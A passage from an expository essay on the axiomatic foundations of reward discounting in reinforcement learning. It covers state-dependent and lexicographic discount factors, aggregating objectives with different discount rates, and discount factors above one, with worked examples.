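This condition is called temporal γ-indifference because γ(t) denotes the discount factor. It compares two gambles. The first gives the agent a chance of lottery $A$ after a delay of $t$, and otherwise lottery $B$ immediately. The second is the same gamble with $A$ and $B$ swapped. The agent must be indifferent between the two.

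Suppose $A$ is better than $B$. Putting $t$ before both of them shrinks the advantage of $A$ to $\Gamma(t)$ times its original size. To make up for this, the delayed lottery must be $1/\Gamma(t)$ times as likely as the immediate one. With a factor of 0.5, the delayed lottery has probability 2/3 and the immediate one 1/3. With a factor of 1, both probabilities are 1/2, and the agent doesn't care which lottery is delayed, however much better $A$ is than $B$.

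The traveller to the island satisfies this condition. Her ferry has a reward of 5 and a factor of 0.9, her sailing boat has a reward of 10 and a factor of 0.5, and the two houses are worth 100 and 0. "At once" means her holiday begins at the house, with no crossing.

| Crossing | Chance of the delayed house | Good house after the crossing, or bad house at once | Bad house after the crossing, or good house at once |
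|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 1/1.9, or 52.6% | (95 + 0.9 × 0)/1.9 = 50 | (5 + 0.9 × 100)/1.9 = 50 |
| Sailing boat | 1/1.5, or 66.7% | (60 + 0.5 × 0)/1.5 = 40 | (10 + 0.5 × 100)/1.5 = 40 |

### Why the condition is exact

Suppose that $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \Gamma(t)\,u(h)$ for every history $h$. Taking averages gives the same equation for lotteries, so the left side of the condition has the utility

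$$\frac{r(t) + \Gamma(t)\,u(A) + \Gamma(t)\,u(B)}{1+\Gamma(t)}.$$

Exchanging $A$ and $B$ leaves this expression unchanged, so both sides have the same utility and the agent is indifferent.

For the converse, start with the utility function that the vNM axioms provide, and set the utility of the empty history to 0. Let $r(t)$ be the utility of the history that consists of $t$ alone. Now apply the condition with a history $h$ as $A$ and the empty history as $B$. Multiplying both sides by $1 + \Gamma(t)$ gives

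$$u(t \cdot h) + \Gamma(t) \times 0 = r(t) + \Gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which is the discounted form. Bowling and colleagues have also published a formal version of the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Unlike Koopmans' postulates, this condition contains the discount factor. It still restricts preferences, and so is not circular, because one pair of probabilities must work for every $A$ and $B$. Bowling and colleagues also show that, if factors may exceed 1, the condition is equivalent to memorylessness, which contains no number. Their proof covers positive factors. It does not extend to a factor of 0, because the agent is then indifferent between all continuations after the transition, which temporal γ-indifference permits but memorylessness does not.

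Limiting the discount factor to at most 1 adds a weak form of impatience. Consider an agent that prefers lottery $A$ to lottery $B$ and is offered two fair coin tosses. The first gives either $A$ at once or $B$ after a delay, and the second gives either $B$ at once or $A$ after a delay. The agent never prefers the second toss.

The condition also offers a way to measure the factor. Let $A$ be the transition $t$ itself and $B$ the empty history. The agent must then be indifferent between $t$ for certain and a lottery that gives $t$ twice in a row with probability $1/(1+\Gamma(t))$ and otherwise nothing. Someone who would exchange a day's skiing for a 52.6% chance of two days, but for no smaller chance, has a factor of about 0.9. (The question fails if $t$ is worth nothing, and then we have to use some other history in place of the second $t$.)

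Bowling and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that recovers every reward and factor from an agent's preferences. The bus engine has four transitions, so the algorithm needs only nine histories: the empty one, each transition once and each transition twice. One of them, "high mileage, replace, high mileage, replace", can never happen because a replaced engine always has low mileage, but the manager must still be able to say how good it would be.

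### One factor for every transition

So far, each transition can have its own factor. For the factor to be constant, a single number γ must satisfy the condition for every transition. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the axiom in this form and prove that it yields $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma\,u(h)$. The traveller violates it because, if we use the ferry's probabilities for the sailing boat, the two lotteries have different values, 60/1.9 (about 31.6) and 100/1.9 (about 52.6).

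We can also state the requirement without mentioning γ. For any transitions $t$ and $t'$, and any lotteries $A$ and $B$, the agent must satisfy

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(t' \cdot B) \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{2}(t' \cdot A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(t \cdot B).$$

The rewards for $t$ and $t'$ appear on both sides and cancel, leaving $\big(\Gamma(t) - \Gamma(t')\big)\big(u(A) - u(B)\big) = 0$. If the agent prefers some lottery to another, this equation holds in every case only if all the factors are equal. Bowling and colleagues prove the indifference for a factor of 1, and the same algebra works for any constant factor. This is the same choice between matched and mixed lotteries as before, with actions in place of consumption.

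Suppose a coin flip decides both the traveller's crossing and her house. If the ferry comes with the good house and the boat with the bad one, her expected utility is (95 + 10)/2 = 52.5. If the houses are swapped, it is (60 + 5)/2 = 32.5. Each crossing and each house is equally likely in both cases, so an agent with a constant discount factor would be indifferent between them.

### Does reason require a uniform factor?

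The traveller seems rational. Her ranking is complete and transitive, she maximizes expected utility, and once on the island she still wants what she planned on the quay. No series of trades can leave her where she started but poorer, because she only accepts trades that raise her expected utility. Shakerinava and colleagues present the uniform axiom as the source of a commonly used formula, not as a requirement of rationality.

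The other axioms don't imply the view that only the passage of time should reduce the weight of the future, and that equal times should reduce it equally. One could argue for this view, but it is a claim about what matters. Even someone who holds it needs a uniform factor only if all transitions take equally long, and a slow boat takes longer than a fast ferry. Likewise, someone who discounts only for the risk of dying needs a uniform factor only if all transitions are equally dangerous.

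Engineers usually do not apply a uniform discount factor either. Bowling and colleagues point out that in tasks that end, the factor is typically a constant below 1 until the end, where it is 0.

Using the same discount factor for every transition therefore looks to me like a modelling convenience, except for agents who already have a reason to treat all transitions alike. Without it, the manager of the bus engine would need four discount factors as well as four rewards.

 

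In one version of Bowling and colleagues' theory, the designer does the discounting instead of the agent. The designer multiplies each reward by all the discount factors so far, and the agent adds up the rewards it receives. This is the method of carrying the discount in the state, with γ = 1. It gives every goal that satisfies the axioms a constant discount factor, but the traveller's reward for the same house then depends on how she got there.

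### Histories or prospects?

Pitis objects to theories that begin with rankings of trajectories, for the reasons the two couriers illustrate. He would rather rank prospects first and then calculate each trajectory's value from the resulting rewards and discount factors.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their approach simpler than Pitis's. They add one axiom to the vNM axioms, whereas they count two axioms and an assumption in Pitis's theory. They also rank a countable set of trajectories instead of a vast space of policies. This simplicity doesn't answer Pitis's doubt that rankings of trajectories should satisfy the vNM axioms at all.

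A better answer is that a history contains more than its result. The reckless courier's history includes the decision to take the icy road, so a reward can penalize that decision whether or not the courier skids. The history doesn't include how the courier would have handled a skid. An employer may care about that even when judging a trip on which nothing went wrong, and such an employer has no settled ranking of histories. Pitis's formula doesn't give this employer what they want either. Before the trip, it counts the plan for a skid in proportion to the chance of skidding, but the plan makes no difference to the sum of the rewards along a trip without a skid.

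Ranking histories has an advantage when the environment is unknown, because someone can rank them before learning how likely each one is and can keep the same goal in a different environment. A prospect already includes the probabilities of everything that might happen, so a ranking of prospects applies to only one environment. Both approaches depend on comparisons that no agent ever faces, since ranking histories involves comparing impossible ones and ranking prospects involves comparing starting states. The two approaches arrive at nearly the same discounted formula and differ mainly in how they justify it.

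### Goals without discounting and goals that end

Bowling and colleagues' axioms concern finite histories, so comparing policies that run forever requires a separate rule. Under their rule, one policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the history it has produced so far is always at least as good in expectation as the other's.

This rule covers goals without discounting, where every factor is 1 and the agent compares running totals. Suppose one job pays 3 a day after training that costs 100, and another pays 2 a day with no training. After $n$ days the totals are $3n - 100$ and $2n$, so the first job is ahead from day 101 onwards. Bowling and colleagues prove in general that a policy with a higher average reward eventually has a higher total and stays ahead. If two jobs both pay 2 a day and one adds a signing bonus of 5, the averages are equal, but the agent prefers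 the job with the bonus because its total stays 5 higher.

Oddly, the rule can also fail to rank two policies even though the agent can rank all finite histories. Suppose one policy brings repeating rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and another brings repeating rewards of 0, 1, 1, 0. The first is ahead in total reward after one step, level after two, behind after three and level again after four. This pattern repeats forever, so neither policy is at least as good as the other.

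Even with discounting, comparing running totals can give a different ranking from comparing infinite sums. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 now and nothing afterwards beats a reward of 1 in every period if we compare running totals, because the discounted total of the second always stays below 10. Their infinite discounted sums are both 10, so Koopmans and Pitis would call them equally good. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes the running-total rule as a natural choice but only one of several.

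A goal that ends needs a discount factor of 0 on its last transition, as in White's scheme. Temporal γ-indifference then reduces to $t \cdot A \sim t \cdot B$. For example, if a delivery robot's goal ends when it hands over its parcel, nothing that happens afterward affects how well it did.

### Rewards that are vectors

All these theorems rely on the vNM axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that representing a goal by a reward of this kind means assuming that the goal satisfies all five axioms, and they ask whether that is always appropriate. Completeness, for example, requires a person either to prefer one of a walk on the beach and breakfast or to be indifferent between them. Some philosophers think that certain goods can't be compared.

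Shakerinava and colleagues keep completeness but drop continuity. Continuity implies that a small enough risk of the worst outcome is always worth taking for a large enough gain. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that, without continuity, utilities become vectors (lists of numbers) compared in lexicographic order. As with words in a dictionary, a later entry matters only if all the earlier ones are tied.

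With memorylessness as well, the reward for an event $e$ becomes a vector $r(e)$, and its discount factor becomes a matrix $G(e)$:

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + G(e)\,u(\tau), \qquad G(e) = \begin{pmatrix} g_1 & 0 \\ c & g_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the case with two entries, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are positive. The zero in the top right corner prevents the less important entry from affecting the more important one. The number $c$ can have any value, because it adds the same amount to both futures if they tie on the first entry, and the second entry is irrelevant if they don't. Memorylessness here has an exception for events that end everything, whose matrix is all zeros. An MDP with rewards and discount factors of this kind is a lexicographic MDP.

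The main example is a safety-first agent, which will not accept any additional chance of a disaster, however small, for any other benefit. The first entry of its utility is minus the probability of disaster. The second is the expected value of everything else, with histories that end in disaster counting as 0.

Suppose an event is worth 5, has a factor of 0.9, and is followed by a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of a future worth 20. The first entry is −0.1, and the second is 0.9 × (5 + 0.9 × 20) = 20.7. The agent would prefer a 9% chance of disaster and nothing else of value, because −0.09 is larger than −0.1.

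If a single γ satisfies temporal γ-indifference for every event, both entries have that constant factor. But a factor below 1 is incompatible with putting safety first in this way. With γ = 0.9, an 11% chance of disaster next period would count as 9.9% now, so the agent would choose it over a 10% chance today. If disaster is equally bad whenever it happens, the first entry's factor must be 1, and only the second entry's can be below 1.

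Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if $g_1$ and $g_2$ are always below 1, some policy without memory or randomness is best from every starting state. This guarantee is an advantage over constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximizes one reward while keeping the expected total of another within a limit. Constrained MDPs lack the guarantee, and their best policy may need to choose actions at random. But $g_1$ = 1 when safety comes first, so the proof does not cover that case without a further assumption, such as a deadline.

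Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that rule out all trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. An agent that always puts safety first would give up everything else it values to reduce the chance of disaster by even one in a billion.

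## 2023: combining objectives that have different discount factors

Agents that accept trade-offs between their objectives can combine them in a weighted sum, but this can fail when the objectives have different discount factors. For example, *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives every objective its own constant factor. Pitis (2023) proved that such objectives cannot in general be combined into a single ranking that meets his axioms, even if the combined discount factor is allowed to vary with the state and the action.

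### An agent that never starts work

His example is an agent that chooses between work and play each day. A day of play pays 0.5 and belongs to an objective with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work pays 0.3 and belongs to an objective with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two totals:

| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
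| Always work | 0 | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work | 0.50 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow, so the agent plays. The next morning it faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

An agent with either objective alone would keep to its plans. The inconsistency comes from adding the two together, and it resembles the behaviour of Ben, the hyperbolic discounter.

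### The axioms and Harsanyi's theorem

Pitis's theorem shows that the problem is not specific to these numbers. It uses the following conditions:

- The vNM axioms hold for each objective's ranking of prospects and for the combined ranking.
- Each of these rankings is dynamically consistent.
- If two prospects are equally good for every objective, they are equally good overall. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

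The proof also relies on technical conditions, including enough variety among the possible futures that two of them can differ for one objective and tie for all the others.

Pareto indifference is a weak condition, since it doesn't require the agent to prefer what every objective favours. But in 1955 John Harsanyi proved that, together with the vNM axioms, it allows the objectives to be combined only as a weighted sum.

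With two objectives, Pareto indifference means that the overall value of a prospect depends only on its values for those objectives, so we can write it as $f(u_1, u_2)$. Now toss a fair coin between a prospect with the values (2, 0) and one with the values (0, 4). The toss has the values (1, 2), because each objective ranks lotteries by expected utility. The combined ranking does too, so $f(1, 2)$ must lie halfway between $f(2, 0)$ and $f(0, 4)$. The same reasoning applies to any two prospects and any probability, and only a weighted sum plus a constant passes every such test:

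$$U = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + \cdots + c.$$

The weights may be negative unless we also require the agent to prefer whatever every objective favours.

### Why the factors must be equal

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy Π. The generalized Bellman relation holds for the combined value, with some reward $R$ and factor Γ, and for each objective, with its own $R_i$ and $\Gamma_i$. If we put both into Harsanyi's sum, we get

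$$R + \Gamma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}[U_i(s',\Pi)] + c\Big) = \sum_i w_i\Big(R_i + \Gamma_i\,\mathbb{E}[U_i(s',\Pi)]\Big) + c.$$

Now write the same equation for another policy Ω, which differs from Π for objective $i$ and ties with it for all the others. When we subtract one equation from the other, the rewards, the constants and the other objectives cancel, leaving

$$w_i\,(\Gamma - \Gamma_i)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[U_i(s',\Pi)] - \mathbb{E}[U_i(s',\Omega)]\Big) = 0.$$

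The last bracket is not zero, so either objective $i$ has zero weight or its discount factor equals the combined one. All objectives with nonzero weight must therefore have the same discount factor.

A variable factor $\Gamma(s,a)$ does not avoid this result, because the proof concerns one state and one action at a time. After a day of play, the combined factor would have to be both 0.5 for the play objective and 0.9 for the work objective.

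The example shows this without algebra. After a day of play, "play once more, then work" is worth 3.20 and "work" is worth 3.00. Before that day, the same two continuations give totals of 3.18 and 3.20. Multiplying both values by any positive number and adding the same reward for the day to each can't reverse their order. The traveller whose ferry and boat had different factors didn't have this problem, because each crossing had a single factor for everything that followed it.

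Someone who rejects the veil of ignorance could let the weights differ from state to state. If every action has a deterministic result, the argument above requires each weight to change in proportion to $\Gamma_i/\Gamma$ as the agent moves. But when the agent returns to a state, all the weights must return to their old values, which is possible only if the product of the discount factors around the loop is the same for every objective. The procrastinator is in the same state every morning, so state-dependent weights do not help it. They help only if states never recur, which we can ensure by including the agent's history in the state.

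### Rewards that depend on history

This is how Pitis resolves the impossibility. He keeps all the axioms for the combined ranking but lets the reward depend on more than the current state and action. Each objective needs one extra number, its current weight, which changes after every step:

$$w_i' = w_i\,\frac{\Gamma_i(s,a)}{\Gamma(s,a)}.$$

The agent's reward is the sum of the objectives' rewards, each multiplied by its current weight. This is the earlier method of carrying the discount in the state, with a separate number for each objective.

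Suppose the combined factor is 0.9 and both weights start at 1. The weight of work stays at 1, while the weight of play is multiplied by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, each day. On the second morning, working from then on is worth 3.00. Playing for another day first is worth 0.556 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 3, or about 2.98, so the agent starts work, as it planned.

The new values also agree with the original ones. Seen from the first day, the two plans are worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20 and 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.978 = 3.18. A different combined factor would lead to the same choices, because only the ratio of the weights matters.

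An agent without memory cannot reach 3.20. If it plays with the same probability $q$ every day, its total is $q + 3(1-q)$, which is at most 3.00. To do better, it has to know whether it has already had its day of play. Counting the days is enough here because both factors are constant. If the factors depended on what the agent did, it would need the separate weights.

The drawback of this solution is that the impatient objective soon has almost no weight. After ten days, the weight of play is about 1/357 of the weight of work, and a day of play would need a reward above 107 to be worth a day off. This matches the play objective's own discounting on the first day, which gave very little weight to play ten days later. But if the objectives belong to two people, the impatient one may well want to renegotiate.

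### N-step commitment and historical discounting

Pitis also discusses two compromises. In N-step commitment, the agent follows its plan for $N$ steps and then plans again from scratch, with the original weights. If the procrastinator can go back to playing after a spell of work, it will play on the first day of every $N$ and work on the others. Judged from the first day, this is worth:

| Days between new plans | Total value |
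|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 3.04 |
| Never plans again | 3.20 |

Even short commitments remove most of the loss, and the agent still spends some of its time on play. But the agent gives up dynamic consistency at the end of each commitment, when it abandons its plan to keep working. It also has to remember how much of the current commitment is left.

Historical discounting makes the change gradual. The agent still considers how it ranked its options in the past, but older rankings count for less. In one simple version, the value of a plan is its value as seen today, plus η times its value as seen yesterday, plus η² times its value as seen the day before, and so on back to the first day. To compute this, the agent updates each objective's weight daily by multiplying it by η and by that objective's discount factor, then adding 1.

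With η = 0.9, the weights of play and work are 1.45 and 1.81 on the second day, so play is still ahead, by 0.73 to 0.54. By the fourth day the weights are 1.74 and 3.00, and work is ahead by 0.90 to 0.87. The agent therefore plays for three days and then works. On the first day, this sequence was worth 3.06. If η is two thirds or less, the agent never starts work.

This version is also dynamically inconsistent, since the agent planned one day of play and took three. But the weight of play does not shrink to zero, and the two weights settle at about 1.82 and 5.26. After that, the agent ranks its options in almost, but not exactly, the same way every day, so it could still reverse a plan if it faced a different pair of options.

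### Groups whose members discount differently

Economists had already found similar results for groups. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, a working version of an article they published in 2015, give the example of Constantine and Patience, who have the same utility function but daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They make joint decisions by adding their discounted utilities. Offered 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, they choose today, because the total is 20 rather than 19.5. If both options come a day later, they choose to wait for the 15, because the total is 13.35 rather than 13.

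Any weighted sum has this bias towards the present if it gives positive weight to people with the same utility function and different discount factors. As outcomes move further into the future, the impatient members' weights shrink fastest, so the group's discount factor rises towards that of its most patient member. Jackson and Yariv show that if members' factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group gives an outcome $t$ periods away a weight of $1/(1+t)$, the same as Ben does, even though every member discounts exponentially.

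Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, explain in two equations why no single factor γ can match such a sum. If the first of two members has the weight ω, we need

$$\omega\gamma_1 + (1-\omega)\gamma_2 = \gamma, \qquad \omega\gamma_1^2 + (1-\omega)\gamma_2^2 = \gamma^2.$$

With equal weights, Constantine and Patience have an average discount factor of 0.65, whose square is 0.4225, but the average of their squared factors is 0.445. If their factors differ, both equations hold only when one member has all the weight.

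A group might instead give up weighted sums and discount by 0.65. Jackson and Yariv show that a group that averages its members' discount factors can reject a change that every member prefers. In their example, one member cares only about the first period and another doesn't discount at all, so the average factor is 0.5. Consumption is initially equal in three periods, and a proposed change adds 1 unit in the first, takes away 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. If utility equals consumption, each member gains 1 unit. But with the average factor, the change is worth 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the group rejects it.

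Their main theorem generalizes this. If a group's utility function is smooth, respects unanimous preferences, and satisfies stationarity and separability, the group must use the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members share a discount factor, the group must also use that member's utility function, making that member a dictator.

Majority voting doesn't help either, because it can produce a cycle. Suppose the previous example also has a third member, with a factor of 0.5, and a third option, a second change that adds 2 units in the first period, subtracts 6 in the second and adds 3 in the third. A majority then prefers the first change to no change, a majority prefers the second change to the first, and a majority prefers no change to the second.

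Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) had reached a related result for groups in which each person may have their own consumption. If the group respects unanimity, plans consistently and ignores the past, its members' utilities must be additive and its welfare function must be a weighted sum of them. If its preferences are also stationary, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

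In Pitis's theorem, the objectives correspond to the group's members, and any objective whose discount factor differs from that of the combined objective gets no weight. The economists' results rule out a constant factor for the group, and Pitis's theorem also rules out one that varies with states and actions.

His solution also has a predecessor in economics. In 2018, Millner and Heal pointed out that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance. A group can give every member a say and still keep to its plans if it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year. Constantine's weight halves, Patience's falls by a fifth, and the group then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Pitis's rule for constant discount factors.

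### Giving up dynamic consistency

Since the conditions conflict, a group or an agent must give up at least one. One option is to accept that preferences over plans will change and, as Strotz suggested, to choose only among plans that will be carried out. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) looks for such a plan, called an equilibrium, for a group that must decide when to stop an activity.

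This kind of foresight does not necessarily prevent procrastination. If today's choice has no effect on later ones, playing today is better whatever happens afterwards, because it is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3. The agent could keep working if it believed that one lapse would lead it to play forever, since working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever only 1.00. But after a lapse, it would have every reason to start working again.

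In a laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv had students choose between payments for groups with different discount factors. Three quarters of the students favoured the present in the way that Constantine and Patience do, and fewer than 2% were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. The experiment shows violations of stationarity, but it doesn't show that people accept changes of plan when they decide for others, because, as Millner and Heal point out, each student made only one-off choices.

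An agent that gives up dynamic consistency can end up with an outcome that it ranks, at every moment, as the worst available. I can't see a good reason to accept this when the agent could instead remember one number for each objective.

### Giving up Pareto indifference or imposing a common rate

Using a single discount factor for every objective restores consistency, but it ignores each objective's own discount factor. With a common factor and fixed weights, the procrastinator faces the same comparison between work and play every day. With the original weights, it always plays, because play's 0.5 is more than work's 0.3. If work has more than five thirds of the weight of play, it always works. No common factor makes one day of play followed by work the uniquely best plan, although that plan has the highest total under the objectives' own factors.

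A common rate is easier to defend if the individual rates are flawed. Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, argue that upbringing and social circumstances shape people's patience, so a society need not treat differences in patience as matters of taste. They require society to follow a unanimous preference only if the preferred option is better for every member at every member's discount factor. Society must still adopt the factor of one of its members, but it can choose which. If its rule for choosing also treats everyone alike, and the chosen factor doesn't jump when members' factors change slightly, the rule must be a generalized median, such as the ordinary median or the highest factor.

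Feng and Ke weaken the Pareto condition in another way. They require society to respect a preference only if everyone in the present and future generations shares it. This makes a constant factor possible because future generations care about their own time more than the present generation does. Suppose everyone has a discount factor of 0.5. A planner can give the present generation a weight of 1, the next 0.2, the one after that 0.14, and so on. Consumption next period then counts for 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and consumption in the period after that for 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.14 = 0.49, as it would with a constant factor of 0.7.

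If everyone has the same utility function and a constant discount factor, any social discount factor above the least patient person's is acceptable. If people's utility functions differ enough and the horizon is long, the social factor generally has to exceed the most patient person's. For Constantine and Patience, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This solution suits climate policy, where later generations have their own interests. It is less suitable for an agent with two objectives, unless we treat tomorrow's objectives as separate parties with a claim on today's decision.

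A group can also keep both unanimity and stationarity by giving up the independence axiom. *Monotone additive statistics* shows this for groups that choose between single rewards arriving at random times. Suppose a reward is equally likely to come today or in two years. Constantine considers this as good as a fixed delay of about 0.68 years, and Patience considers it as good as one of about 0.89 years. The group can average these delays and treat the gamble as a delay of about 0.78 years. Adding the same independent delay to two options changes both averages equally, so their ranking stays the same. But the result covers only one reward at a time, so it doesn't determine how the procrastinator should divide its days.

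### Letting the past count

The remaining option is to give up time invariance and let the weights depend on history. Millner and Heal defend this with a story about identical twins, the impatient Ada and the patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each of them half. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share. A planner whose preferences are time invariant sees the same two women with unequal savings and takes money from Bertha to give to Ada. A time-consistent planner doesn't redistribute the money, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

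Millner and Heal show that shrinking weights are equivalent to constant weights on each person's lifetime utility, discounted from the starting date. Ada's weight falls because she preferred to have more of her utility early, not because the planner cares less about her. In *Time-consistent fair social choice*, Miyagishima similarly argues that a society should hold people responsible for their past choices. Otherwise, a duty to reduce inequality conflicts with time consistency and the Pareto principle, even if everyone has the same preferences.

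Some evidence also suggests that real households behave this way. According to Millner and Heal, a 2014 study by Abi Adams and colleagues strongly rejected the hypothesis that households have one discount factor and fixed weights. It found considerable support for consistent planning with weights that change over time.

Hayashi and Lombardi object to time-consistent plans of this kind. If one member of a society is completely myopic, such a plan gives that person something on the first day and nothing after that. They doubt that any planner could stick to it. They also object that time consistency alone is a weak requirement, since a society can satisfy it by choosing any ranking on the first day and committing to it.

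The second complaint has less force when the first day's ranking must also satisfy Pareto indifference, because the ranking is then a weighted sum by Harsanyi's theorem. The first complaint is more serious. The history-dependent rule needs a starting date, so two agents in identical situations may act differently just because one began earlier. The twins' inheritance provides a natural starting date, but when a country discovers oil that will last for generations, no starting date is binding on later generations, and Millner and Heal expect each generation to decide afresh.

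History-dependent weights are therefore most convincing for a fixed set of objectives or people with a clear beginning. The designer of an artificial agent should first ask where the separate discount factors came from. Replacing them with a common factor loses nothing of value if someone chose them only to make learning easier, but it disregards part of what the agent's users want if the separate factors express what those users care about.

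## 2017 to 2026: discount factors above one and when total value stays finite

Pitis's discount factors can exceed 1 at individual steps, unlike Epstein's and White's. A factor above 1 means a difference between two futures counts for more just before an action than just after it.

Some discount factors above 1 are harmless. Suppose someone discounts by 0.9 a day but, as in Strotz's champagne example, weights everything on a birthday 1.3 times as much. If we measure utility in each day's own units, the factor from the eve to the birthday is 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, and the factor from the birthday to the next day is 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69. Their product is 0.81, the same as for two ordinary days.

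Growth can have a similar effect. Suppose an investor's wealth grows by 44% in a good year and utility is the square root of consumption. Spending the same share of wealth then brings 1.2 times as much utility as before. If the state leaves out wealth, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 for that year.

### The argument from repetition

Epstein gives a short argument against factors above 1, and Pitis attributes the same reasoning to Meyer. Suppose consuming $c$ has a factor of 1.2, and program $y$ is better than program $z$ by 1 unit. If $c$ comes before both, the difference grows to 1.2. After ten repetitions of $c$ it is about 6.2, and after fifty it is about 9,100. The difference grows without limit as $c$ is repeated, so the utility function must be unbounded.

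Epstein's utility function must be bounded. Consumption in each period lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, and his version of continuity makes the distant future nearly irrelevant, so any continuous utility function on these consumption programs has a highest and a lowest value. In an appendix, Epstein uses a weaker version of continuity and has to assume boundedness directly.

A factor of exactly 1 requires a separate argument. As in the proof for a constant factor, $v(c)$ would have to be 0, so putting $c$ before a program would never change its utility. But putting $c$ before any program enough times makes it almost the same as consuming $c$ forever, so by continuity all programs would be equally good.

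Epstein also ranks lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes, which can produce infinite expected losses when utility is unbounded. Suppose $c$ has a discount factor of 2, and a lottery puts $c$ before $y$ exactly $n$ times with probability $1/2^n$. Replacing $y$ with $z$ lowers utility by $2^n$ units with probability $1/2^n$. Each $n$ therefore adds 1 unit to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Pitis rules out this case by allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

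### Pitis's reply

The argument assumes that the step can be repeated. Pitis replies that an agent does not have to rank sequences that its environment makes impossible. A chess player can open by moving a pawn to e4 but cannot make that move forever, so nobody needs to evaluate an endless series of such moves.

Another of his examples allows repetition but makes it unlikely. On the cliff, suppose that staying on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 1.2, but half the time the walker trips and slides down to the middle path, where the best plan is worth 80. The utility of trying to stay on the high path satisfies

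$$U = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5\,U + 0.5 \times 80),$$

so it is 182.5. The weight on the future grows by 1.2 a step, but the chance of still being on the high path halves, so the expected weight shrinks by a factor of 0.6. A lucky walker could stay up for any number of steps, so the rewards along a single walk have no upper limit. Their expected total is still finite.

Epstein and Pitis disagree about which futures a rational agent must be able to rank. Epstein includes every sequence of consumption levels, each available for certain. This is reasonable for a consumer, since eating a meal today does not usually prevent eating the same meal tomorrow. Pitis includes only the prospects that policies can produce in one particular environment. His reply succeeds for an agent that will never leave that environment.

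However, the preferences may not make sense in other environments. If the walker's balance improves and it trips only 20% of the time, the same reward and factor give a utility of 1,105. If it trips at most one time in six, the total is infinite. Someone who wants a goal to carry over to new environments therefore has a reason to keep every factor at or below 1, as Bowling and colleagues do.

### What replaces γ < 1

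Even in a single environment, the factors can't all be large. For a policy π, define a matrix with one row and one column for each state:

$$M^\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\Gamma(s,a)\,p(s' \mid s,a).$$

Each entry is the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$, multiplied by the discount factor for the action taken. Multiplying the matrix by itself $n$ times gives the expected weights on rewards $n$ steps ahead. If $r^\pi$ lists the expected reward in each state, the total value is

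$$r^\pi + M^\pi r^\pi + (M^\pi)^2 r^\pi + \cdots$$

The spectral radius of the matrix, written $\rho(M^\pi)$, is the factor by which these weights grow or shrink per step in the long run. For a finite matrix, it is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. *Dynamic Programming* describes it as a long-run geometric average of the discount factors. The sum converges for every set of rewards exactly when the spectral radius is below 1. If the discount factor is a constant γ, the spectral radius is γ, so the usual condition γ < 1 is a special case.

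Suppose an agent alternates between states A and B, with a factor of 1.2 from A to B and 0.7 from B to A. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.2 \\ 0.7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.84 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every round trip multiplies the weights by 0.84, so the spectral radius is √0.84, or about 0.917. If each step brings a reward of 1, the weights from A are 1, 1.2, 0.84, 1.008, 0.706 and so on. They sum to 2.2/(1 − 0.84) = 13.75, and the total from B is 10.625. If the factor from B to A were 0.85, the product would be 1.02 and both totals would be infinite.

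Calculating the values also works differently, because an update can increase the largest error. In the loop, if both initial guesses are wrong by 1, the errors are 1.2 and 0.7 after one update, and both are 0.84 after two. Toda (2021) handles this in *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* by tracking a separate error for each state. The proof then uses a matrix with a spectral radius below 1 in place of the usual single number below 1.

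A change of units like the farmer's also removes the factor above 1. Multiplying all utilities measured from B by about 1.31 makes both factors 0.917. More generally, if a policy's matrix in a finite problem has a spectral radius below 1, some choice of units makes every row sum to less than 1. Anyone who rejects comparisons between starting states therefore has no reason to object to a single factor above 1.

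### How horizon continuity gives the condition

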